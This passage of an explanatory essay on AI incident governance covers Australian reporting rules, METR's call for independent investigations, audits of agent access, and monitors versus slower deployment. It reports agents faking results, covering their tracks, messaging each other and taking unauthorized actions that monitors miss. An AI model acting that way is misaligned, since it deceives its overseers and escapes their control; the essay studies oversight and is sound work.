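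Kwon supported mandatory reporting, and the government moved toward it in November by accepting all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), this means the government will *consider* mandatory, time-bound reporting and explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. It also plans an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, under legislation due in 2027.

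Another recommendation is that officials consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent." A company that developed a harmful AI model could be liable if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would need to examine the company's precautions but would not have to prove what the agent's objectives were. The outcome would depend largely on which steps courts considered reasonable. After the repeated warnings of May and June, a company would find it hard to defend restarting a test without checking for communication between agents.

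No such offence applied to the Medicare breach. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police told parliament they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. The public can read the review's recommendations but can't check the evidence behind them, because the findings remain unpublished.

The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency, recommends in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* that organizations name one executive to be accountable for the risks of their own AI use. Staff would then know whom to tell about a risk, though the executive could still make a bad decision.

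### Outside investigations and audits

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log their agents' misbehavior systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they faked results or tried to cover their tracks.

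Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause in training and assess whether the company's planned fix would address it. They would need to interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower initial ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

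The outside investigators of the July attack worked under much tighter limits, and another company could have refused to let them in at all.

An audit can check a company's controls before anything goes wrong. Auditors could pick one agent at random from a group and ask staff to show who last changed its instructions, what it can reach and which other agents can send it messages. They could then ask staff to cancel one of its passwords and time how long the agent takes to lose access everywhere. This would test whether staff can reverse a change, which a written policy can't demonstrate.

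Outside checks can be harder for a company to refuse under an audit law such as Illinois's than under a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so a company that ignores an auditor's findings may damage its reputation but faces no penalty under the accord.

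### Slower deployment or better monitors

Christiano argues that AI developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance needed to stop later, when it matters most. The 2026 cases support part of this argument. OpenAI could pause training soon after deciding to, but it first had to notice the danger, and outsiders found weaknesses in the safeguards it relied on. If capabilities improve faster than companies can repair and test their safeguards, each pause may end before the safeguards are ready for the next model.

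The main political objection to slowing down is competition. After the September incidents, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. A pause by one company can also let less careful rivals catch up. Competition doesn't make an unsafe test safer, but it is a reason to coordinate a slowdown.

There is also a case for keeping the current pace and relying on preset limits and automated monitors. These can act within seconds, as the futures market's automatic pause did in 2010, and a 20 percent increase in computing costs is less than the cost of stopping research. An automatic reviewer and separate package stores might have prevented much of what happened in July.

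Monitors can miss unauthorized actions, though, and the number they miss can grow with the number of agents. If agents attempt 200 unauthorized sequences of actions a month and a monitor catches 95 percent, ten get through. Running half as many agents would cut this to five, if their behavior stayed the same. It would also give investigators fewer records to read.

Narrower deployment therefore helps even when monitors are good. A company could begin a test with 20 isolated agents, give them only the tools the task requires, and add more agents once staff have shown that they can detect and reverse an unauthorized change. If each agent takes 60 actions per hour and staff take an hour to respond, 20 agents would take 1,200 actions before anyone stopped them, compared with 72,000 for 1,200 agents. The smaller test might miss behavior that appears only in large groups, so the company would still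 need to increase the number gradually and repeat the checks at each stage.
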